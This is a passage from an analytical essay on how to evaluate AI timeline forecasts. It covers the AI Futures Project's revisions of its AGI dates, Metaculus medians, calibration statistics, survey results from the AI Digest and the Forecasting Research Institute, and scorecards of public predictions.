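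No equivalent limit applies to a series of average dates. Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of averages could come from a coherent forecaster, because the average depends on how extreme the possible outcomes are. An average arrival date that jumps from 2040 to 2090 and back might be reasonable for someone who thinks AGI could take a thousand years. Readers can judge such jumps only if they also know the forecast's spread, since movement in the average should match, in expectation, the fall in the forecast's variance.

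A member of the AI Futures Project gave a similar answer when a reader asked whether a year of new data would reduce the group's uncertainty about the automated coder. The member said the uncertainty should shrink on average, "or else we're messing something up", but could easily grow if timelines lengthened.

### What moved the AI Futures dates

The AI Futures Project publishes an unusually full history of its forecasts. The table shows Daniel Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI (here, AI at the level of top human experts) and for the automated coder. These dates are their overall views, not outputs of the group's computer models.

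| Forecast made | Kokotajlo, AGI | Kokotajlo, coder | Lifland, AGI | Lifland, coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | – | 2031 | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | Late 2029 | January 2035 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | Mid-2028 | About mid-2033 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | – | November 2027 | – | January 2030 |

(The group said in April only that its AGI medians had moved about a year and a half earlier, so those two entries are approximate.)

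The forecast dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. Much of Lifland's 2025 shift came from changes to the group's models. He moved his date from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, after the group corrected its old model and evidence emerged that AI tools had slowed programmers down. He moved it to 2035 in November because of early results from a new model. Kokotajlo said that month that events were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*.

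Kokotajlo and colleagues gave four main reasons for the April 2026 revision, and they are different kinds of reason:

- New data: they added results for three recently tested models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
- A new measuring instrument: METR had replaced the set of tasks it uses to measure time horizons, the length of task that an AI can complete at a given success rate.
- A new reading of the trend: they had thought that time horizons doubled every 5.5 months, and now thought every 4 months (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 months (Lifland). The new models and the new tasks both contributed to this, as did further analysis of old results.
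- A nearer finishing line: Kokotajlo had assumed that an automated coder would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, with 80% success. He cut this to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

Only the first of these reasons is simply news about AI. A new set of tasks can change the measured trend even if no company releases a model, and the cut from three years to one is a judgement about what the measurements mean. Using Opus 4.6 both as a data point and as a reason for the cut isn't necessarily double counting, since a model can be more useful than its time horizon suggests. But a reader who saw only the new median could not tell how much each reason contributed to the change.

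A rough calculation shows how much each change might matter. In April 2026 the longest 80% time horizon was about 1.5 hours. If a working year is 2,000 hours, reaching three years takes about 12 doublings, or 66 months at the old pace and 48 at Kokotajlo's new one. Reaching one year takes 10.4 doublings, or about 42 months at the new pace. The faster doubling therefore saves about 18 months, and the lower requirement saves about six more, or almost nine if it is counted first. The group's model is more complicated and lets the doublings speed up, so its dates are earlier than these. Still, Lifland's median moved by about as much as Kokotajlo's, and the group doesn't list any cut in Lifland's requirement. This also suggests that the lower requirement was not the main cause of Kokotajlo's shift.

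By August Lifland and colleagues had changed their method again, adding two ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. One uses how much AI speeds up programmers, and the other uses the revenue of the leading AI company. In the simplest version of the first, the speed-up minus one doubles every five months, so going from a 2-fold to a 20-fold speed-up takes 21 months, which gives an arrival date of May 2028. Using the 32-fold threshold from their full model would add three to four months.

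Changing methods can make old and new dates impossible to compare. Here, the three methods gave similar dates, and the group's website still offers the old method, so the switch is less likely to have caused the August revision. The methods' agreement is weaker evidence that the dates are right, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. They admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland saw results from the simple version before he chose his inputs for the speed-up method.

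The AI Futures Project's estimate of how fast reality is moving compared with *AI 2027* also rose, from roughly 65% of the scenario's speed in April to 70–90% in August. Some of that increase may come from changes in the grading. In August, the group left out older predictions about benchmarks and computing power, and began to estimate AI's effect on research separately for public and internal models. Kokotajlo moved his median forecast earlier by one month because of the August comparison.

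Isshiki (一色, 2026), an editor at a Japanese technology site, exaggerated the change in the forecast, as the newspapers did with Kokotajlo's change of mind. Isshiki wrote that the December 2025 model had pushed the forecast back by about four years, from 2027 to May 2031. But May 2031 is the date for the automated coder, not AGI, and seems to be the default on the model's website, which used Lifland's settings at the time.

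### The same question and the same people

Metaculus's median forecast for the arrival of weakly general AI was April 2027 in a copy of the page from August 2025. It was November 2027 in a later copy and August 2028 in one from July 2026. By late October, the median had moved earlier again, to September 2027.

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the crowd's median date moved 16 months later while 11 months passed. If the crowd had believed AGI had a constant chance of arriving each month, the passing of time alone would have moved the median 11 months later, and a little bad news could explain the other five. The passing of time can't have caused the move back to an earlier date. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during the three months of that move, which is an obvious possible cause, but the medians don't show why people changed their forecasts.

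Over longer periods, the question itself changes slightly. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts of AGI's arrival, as judged by fixed capability tests, have gone from 50 years away to five. But Metaculus has edited some of its tests during that time, and its 2026 forecasters include people who did not take part in 2020.

A change in who answers can move a forecast date by years. Among predictions made since 2000 in the cleaned set of public predictions, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. A survey that recruited more AGI researchers would report an earlier date even if nobody had changed their mind. Public statements also tend to give dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people, so a quotation from 2015 is hard to compare with a survey from 2025. AI Impacts' surveys recruit people who have published recently, so each round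 reaches a partly new group.

The best way to avoid this problem is to ask the same people again. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters in the summer of 2025, and again in April or May 2026, how much AI will have affected society by 2040. They answered on a scale where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The question was not about AGI, although the title of the Institute's post says that they updated their "AI timelines".

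The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These averages changed little, but 15% of participants moved up by more than a level and 11% moved down by more than a level. The date, the scale and the people stayed the same, so the increase reflects changed beliefs. But everyone had seen the same nine months of AI news, so the increase shouldn't be counted as hundreds of independent pieces of evidence. The Institute could repeat its AGI question in the same way, and ask for the probability by a fixed year such as 2040 as well as the median date.

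### When revising avoids being wrong

A forecaster who revises often is better than one who ignores new evidence, even if frequent revision can look like indecision. In 2018, Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and in early 2020 he raised it to 40%. Nobody would be better informed today if he had stuck to 30% to be consistent. The April 2026 update is subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", and the group has done so.

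A forecaster whose estimates move both earlier and later over time is showing a good sign, but not a required one. Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland's AGI median moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. Progress may have surprised him each time. Or he may have moved too little at first, partly because, as he recalls, he used to discount short timelines on the grounds that people drawn to AI safety were biased towards them. A forecaster who notices a run like this should ask whether the next change is predictable and, if it is, make it now.

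Forecasters can evade responsibility for an old forecast by revising it if the new one replaces it in the record. Suppose that from the start of 2026 someone gives a 90% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, holds that forecast for 22 months, and drops to 10% for the last two. If AGI doesn't arrive, the final forecast has a Brier score of only 0.01. Averaged over the full 24 months, the score is (22 × 0.81 + 2 × 0.01) / 24 = 0.74, which is much worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% throughout. The forecaster was right to revise and deserves the small improvement in the average, but the score should still count the 22 months of misplaced confidence.

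A forecaster's dates can also refer to different events. The AI Futures Project's history of Kokotajlo's AGI medians includes a 2030 date from November 2020 for the "point of no return" and a 2027 date from November 2023 for the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs. The project labels both, so readers can decide whether to count them. Without the labels, a forecaster whose date for AGI had passed could point to an easier milestone and claim to have been right.

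A revision is easiest to check if the forecaster gives the old and new probabilities for the same event by the same date, and explains how much of the change comes from each cause. When the method changes, the forecaster can also run the old method on the new data. If the old method gives 2030 and the new one gives 2028, readers know that the change of method, rather than any change in AI, moved the forecast two years earlier.

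## What a track record can show

A forecaster can revise dates promptly, explain every change, and still know little about AI. AGI can arrive only once, so a track record has to consist of forecasts that can be checked sooner, such as those of test scores and company revenue. Several groups published such records in 2025 and 2026.

### How many forecasts it takes

The table compares two hypothetical forecasters who each give 80% intervals for ten quantities. One is calibrated, and the other is an overconfident forecaster whose intervals contain the answer only half the time.

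| Intervals that hold, out of ten | Calibrated forecaster | Overconfident forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 68% | 5% |
| 7 | 20% | 12% |
| 6 | 9% | 21% |
| 5 or fewer | 3% | 62% |

Someone whose 80% intervals contain the true answer at least eight times out of ten is probably not badly overconfident. But a pass mark of eight fails almost one in three calibrated forecasters. Thirty intervals work much better. With a pass mark of 20, 97% of calibrated forecasters pass, compared with 5% of forecasters whose 80% intervals hold only half the time. Milder overconfidence is harder to detect. It takes about 200 intervals to distinguish a forecaster whose 80% intervals hold 80% of the time from one whose intervals hold 70% of the time, with a 5% risk of error either way.

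These figures assume that the results are independent, and AI milestones tend to rise together. One better training method can lift scores in coding, maths and computer use at once, so a forecaster who didn't expect it misses on all three. If ρ is the correlation between any two intervals holding, n intervals carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For ten intervals and a correlation of 0.3, that is 2.7.

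### What 421 people expected of 2025

The AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people about where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts with the outcomes. On each question, a little over a third of respondents also gave an 80% interval.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that held |
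|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (professional cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
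| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Overall, 77% of the 906 intervals contained the actual outcome, which is very close to 80%. But the intervals cover only seven outcomes, so the sample is smaller than it looks. Of the misses, 47 were on a single revenue figure.

The near-perfect median for FrontierMath was partly luck, because it pooled two groups whose errors partly cancelled. Some people answered before OpenAI unveiled its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%, and their median was around 30% too low. The median among people who answered afterwards was around 10% too high. The 15 people who answered Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) predicted far too high a score on the same benchmark, with a median of 65.7% and a lower quartile of 52%.

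The survey also asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its own ratings of the dangers from its models. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. These medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

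### The expert panel and Benjamin Todd

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. According to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best score on the test's hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the forecast, about five years early. But a quarter of the panel's superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

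In spring 2026, when METR's 80% time horizon for software tasks stood at 1.5 hours, the panel forecast its value at the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a model with a time horizon of 3.1 hours. The public's median forecast was already too low, and the other two could still be exceeded in the almost eight months left in the year.

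Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the panel, scored its forecasts and his own in October 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he ranks superforecasters and the general public as the worst at underestimating AI progress, with AI experts somewhat better. He thinks company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only a little. When they said something would happen in six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have worked well.

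Todd made five formal forecasts of his own:

- FrontierMath: he expected 32% by the end of 2026, which was more than most panellists did. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.
- LiveCodeBench Pro: he expected 23% by the end of 2026, and the best score passed that a year early.
- METR's 80% time horizon: he expected six hours by the end of 2026, with a range of about five to nine, and considers this on track.
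- Work tasks done with AI's help: most forecasters expected 4% by the end of 2025. The outcome was 5.7%, which was inside his interval.
- Revenue of the leading AI companies: he expected $225 billion by the end of 2026, which may prove too high but probably not by enough to fall outside his interval.

He counts three of the five as inside his intervals. If these were 80% intervals, a calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer inside them 26% of the time, so the result is little evidence of overconfidence. The time horizon and revenue forecasts also don't resolve until the end of the year.

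A count taken before the deadline is biased towards finding that forecasts were too low. The best score on a benchmark can only rise, so a forecast that is too low fails as soon as a model beats it, while one that is too high can't fail until the deadline. Todd's October scorecard could show that people had underestimated progress in 2026, but it was too early to show that they had overestimated it. His conclusion may well survive, since several of the misses are huge, but the final count will probably be less one-sided.

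### Are forecasters always too slow?

Todd attributes his misses to two mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he set his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also overlooked that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step on a logarithmic curve as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Forecasters can't all correct for such habits by moving their forecasts earlier, because the direction of the error depends on the quantity and the year. Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament with prize money underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated other measures, including computing power. By contrast, Ajeya Cotra, who finished third in the AI Digest survey, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

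Older records conflict too. After ChatGPT's release, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed 32 milestones that AI researchers had forecast in 2016 and judged their overall pace "just right". Piper and a co-author looked only at language models and concluded that progress in 2022 and 2023 had surprised researchers, superforecasters and nearly everyone else.

### Two outcomes for one benchmark

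Sources can report different outcomes for the same numerical forecast. Todd gives the best LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2025 as 53%, while the Forecasting Research Institute reported 33% for GPT-5.2. The gap probably comes from a different model or a different set of problems. The site keeps changing its problems, and the Institute used the set for the third quarter of 2025. According to a reader of its post, that set had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem is therefore worth almost seven percentage points, and 53% would mean eight correct answers.

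The reader adds that the four leading models at the time of the survey had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them. By that count, GPT-5.2 added two problems to the total AI had solved, a smaller jump than individual models' scores suggest. The experts' forecast was still too low, because the question was about the best single model.

FrontierMath has a similar discrepancy. o3 scored about 25% in OpenAI's own test, but its best result in Epoch AI's testing was 18.7%. The AI Digest survey showed respondents OpenAI's figure as the starting point but used Epoch AI's testing for the outcome, so models had to make up that difference before any gain counted toward the forecast progress. OSWorld scores are even harder to compare over time, because its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025 and a tenth of all its tasks depend on live web pages. Epoch AI first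 recorded the year's best score as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%.

People can also disagree about when an event happened. Todd says AI passed the three-hour time horizon in April 2026, while the Institute says 8 May, probably because he uses the model's date and the Institute uses the date of METR's measurement. A forecasting question that closed on 30 April could have resolved either way, depending on which date was used.

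### How fast reality is following AI 2027

*AI 2027* includes many numerical predictions so that its scenario can be checked later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project gave each one a "pace of progress". A pace of 1 means progress was as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means it was half as fast.

OpenAI, for example, was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario had AI company valuations reaching $500 billion that June, but OpenAI's reached that level in October. The rise took about six months instead of two, so the actual pace was about one third of the scenario's.

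The project then combined 15 such figures, seven of which were about computing power. Their plain average is 75%, and their median is 84%. Grouping the predictions by subject first, so that computing power counts only once, gives between 58% and 66%. The project chose the grouped version and announced roughly 65%, because it thought the amount of computing matters less than what AI can do with it. The choice at least lowered the scenario's score, so it wasn't self-serving.

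Some of the scores depend on what counts as the original prediction. The project had published a graph of time horizons that contained an error. METR's 80% time horizon was progressing at 0.66 times the pace shown in that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the underlying model that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. The 0.66 seems the fairer score because readers saw the graph, although the authors may have believed the prediction from the model run.

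The later mark of only 17% for the speed-up of AI software research combines an error about the starting point with an error about the speed of progress. The forecasters had overestimated how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025, before a METR trial found that AI tools slowed programmers down. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore about the same as their old estimate for the start, even though they think AI became considerably more helpful over the year. In a comment at Second Thoughts, one of them says that this is the main reason for the low mark, and that an 80% mark for money averaged revenue, which was ahead of the scenario, with valuation, which was behind.

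Lifland and colleagues use 75% as their working figure for the August 2026 estimate of 70–90%. They say their biggest numerical error was on public concern about AI. They also call *AI 2027*'s account of mid-2026 "more of a miss", because China doesn't seem to have merged and prioritized its AI projects as the scenario predicted. The scenario underestimated revenue, however. Todd points out that it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

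*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, was more favorable, putting progress "roughly one month behind the scenario". The two estimates differ by only about a month, because six months after the scenario's publication, being one month behind means moving at about 83% of its pace, and moving at 65% means being about two months behind.

The AI Futures Project also uses this pace to forecast. In the scenario, AI takes over coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027, starting 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, so these events would start at the end of 2027 and finish in mid-2029. The project expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moves the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

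This calculation assumes that events are following the scenario's path at a different speed. That is only roughly true, because revenue is ahead of the scenario, valuations are behind it, and China's part of the story is missing. The pace can show that events are moving somewhat more slowly than the scenario, but it isn't precise enough to justify moving an arrival date by a few months.

### Tallies without probabilities

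Many public records count only hits and misses. The 48% success rate of the State of AI Report (2026) rises to 57% if a partial hit counts as half. The same change raises the rate for its ten 2025 predictions from 20% to 45%, because two were hits, five were partial hits and three were misses.

Like any count of successes, these percentages don't measure how hard the predictions were. The report describes most of the predicted events as unlikely. Getting half of them right would be remarkable if each had a 10% chance and poor if each had a 90% chance. The probabilities have not been published, so readers can't tell which case is closer.

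The report also shows that a good prediction can count as a miss under a one-year deadline because it came too early. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China. It correctly marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. A forecast that spread its probability over several years would have earned some credit for being close.

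The problem is worse for lists of executives' statements. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent claims, five of which had been settled by September. The one that came true was that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four that missed include Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's claim that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei's claim that AI would be writing 90% of code.

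Suppose one person had made all five claims and the results were independent. If they had given each claim a 90% chance, they would get one hit or none only about once in 2,000 times, so nobody should trust their probabilities after such a result. If they had given each a 30% chance, the same result would happen 53% of the time and wouldn't count against them. The executives gave deadlines without probabilities, so we can't tell from their score of one in five which case applies.

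Even the correct forecast doesn't show how likely its forecaster thought the outcome was, because it comes from a bet between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two AI safety researchers. Someone who thought a gold medal was only 20% likely would still have reason to bet on it at nine to one.

A tally is still useful because it stops people from quietly forgetting failed deadlines, and it is fair to count a deadline that an executive set without qualification. But a tally is much better evidence that a claim was wrong than that the person who made it forecasts badly.

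### Who forecast, who asked and who graded

Some impressive track records exist because many people made forecasts. Suppose 200 people each publish a detailed story about the next five years, and each story has a 1% chance of looking prophetic. There is an 87% chance that at least one will, and its author will become famous. Daniel Kokotajlo's reputation rests partly on a 2021 essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten describes it as almost entirely right, apart from details such as the date of American chip export limits and a wave of AI propaganda that never came. Readers can't tell from that essay alone how much of its accuracy was due to skill. *AI 2027* is a better test because people were watching Kokotajlo before anyone could check its predictions.

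The choice of questions matters as much. A new benchmark is worth building only if current models do badly on it, which leaves plenty of room for scores to rise. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years. Questions about new benchmarks therefore favour people who expect fast progress, while questions about new laws or company takeovers might favour people who expect nothing to happen. By its own description, the AI Forecast Ledger logs "the loudest public predictions", which tend to be extreme, so a cautious forecast that turned out far too slow is less likely to be included.

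Forecasters who choose their own questions can pick easy ones. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Gary Marcus reports that 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 were correct "by my count". The list included the claims that AI would still be unreliable and that few AI companies would make a profit. Marcus may deserve the score, but he both wrote and marked the predictions, and "reliable" has no agreed threshold. The State of AI Report has the same conflict of interest, but reduces it by never editing a prediction after publication and by giving a reason for every mark, so that others can object.

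An independent grader still has to interpret vague claims. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* acknowledges that a prediction by the AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner holds if read narrowly, as a claim that the very best models stay proprietary. It grades a broader version because Aschenbrenner's policy advice depends on that version.

In one case the Ledger strayed further from the original words. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training them. The Ledger judged this by whether demand for radiologists fell. Their number grew by 17%, so it scored the forecast as a miss. That is a fair verdict on his advice, but it doesn't test whether software can read scans better than people can.

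Forecasters also have reasons to say things they don't quite believe. A company that is raising money benefits if investors expect AGI soon. A professional sceptic benefits if AI progress disappoints, and an activist may prefer to warn too early than too late. These motives make stated probabilities and outside grading more valuable, though they don't make a forecast wrong. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. They add that much of the evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from employees of the leading companies, who have an incentive to emphasise the speedup.

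### From benchmarks to AGI dates

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the best test so far of whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months. They answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate, and had incentives to be accurate and to write arguments that made others more accurate.

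Thirty-eight of the questions had resolved by mid-2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to the AI advances that later occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
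| Score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of 65 to one in favour of the experts' probabilities. That calculation assumes the four results are independent, but all of them reflect the same unexpectedly fast progress in language models. If they were counted as one surprise, the odds would be only between two to one and four to one. Both groups did badly in any case, since the experts gave these results an average probability of 24.6% and the other group gave them 9.7%.

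The experts had also expected advanced AI sooner than the superforecasters had. According to Hadshar, the experts' median date for a system that would pass a two-hour Turing test and three other tests was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. The earlier date is not necessarily the better one.

The tournament's other results don't support such a simple inference. Over all the resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. For 2024, the experts forecast that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, and the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

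The Institute found almost no correlation between individual participants' short-range accuracy and their views on long-term risks, including the risk from AI. The most accurate quarter of participants didn't lean clearly towards either alarm or calm.

This result is weaker evidence than it first appears. It concerns the chance of catastrophe, not the date of AGI, and many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI. Participants' accuracy also varied little, with only 0.18 standard deviations between the best and worst groups, so any correlation with accuracy would be hard to detect. Individuals also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend, so the questions may not have tested the judgement that a forecast of AGI requires.

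The AI Digest survey is more relevant because its questions were about AI and it recorded when respondents expected HLMI. Those who expected it after 2030 were slightly more accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected it by then, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

According to Epoch AI, people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about how much the scores matter. It gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. Their disagreement is largely about whether benchmarks measure progress towards AGI, so if every benchmark rises as both expect, neither has a reason to change his forecast of when AGI will arrive.

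A good record on benchmark forecasts is only weak support for an AGI date. A large miss can be much more informative, because it can discredit the model that produced the date. Suppose a reader gives a slow model of AI progress a 70% chance of being right and a fast model 30%. The slow model implies a 10% chance of AGI by 2035 and the fast one 60%, so her overall probability is 25%.

The slow model had given the next benchmark score a 10% chance, and the fast model had given it 40%. After seeing the score, the forecaster lowers her confidence in the slow model from 70% to 37% and raises her probability of AGI by 2035 to 42%. If the slow model had missed by less, giving the score a 30% chance, her confidence in it would have fallen only to 64%, and her probability of AGI by 2035 would have risen only to 28%.

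This argument works only if the forecaster's AGI date depends on the expectation that proved wrong. If a panellist put AGI at 2050 because she expected coding scores to reach 33% only in 2030, she no longer has that reason for her date. The miss doesn't weaken the forecast of a panellist who expected AI to be excellent at tests and poor at jobs. The panel also gave its median of 2050 several months after its LiveCodeBench miss, so some members may already have adjusted their dates. The Institute plans to identify the most accurate forecasters on such questions and see what they believe about other topics, which will be more informative than comparing group medians.

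Forecasters can say in advance which near-term results would change their long-term forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together to find the questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their beliefs. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%.

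Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027 without naming milestones that should come first. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the prediction about a 6% chance. It credits the company for making a prediction at all but regrets the lack of milestones. The essay had to work them out before anyone could check whether the prediction was on course.
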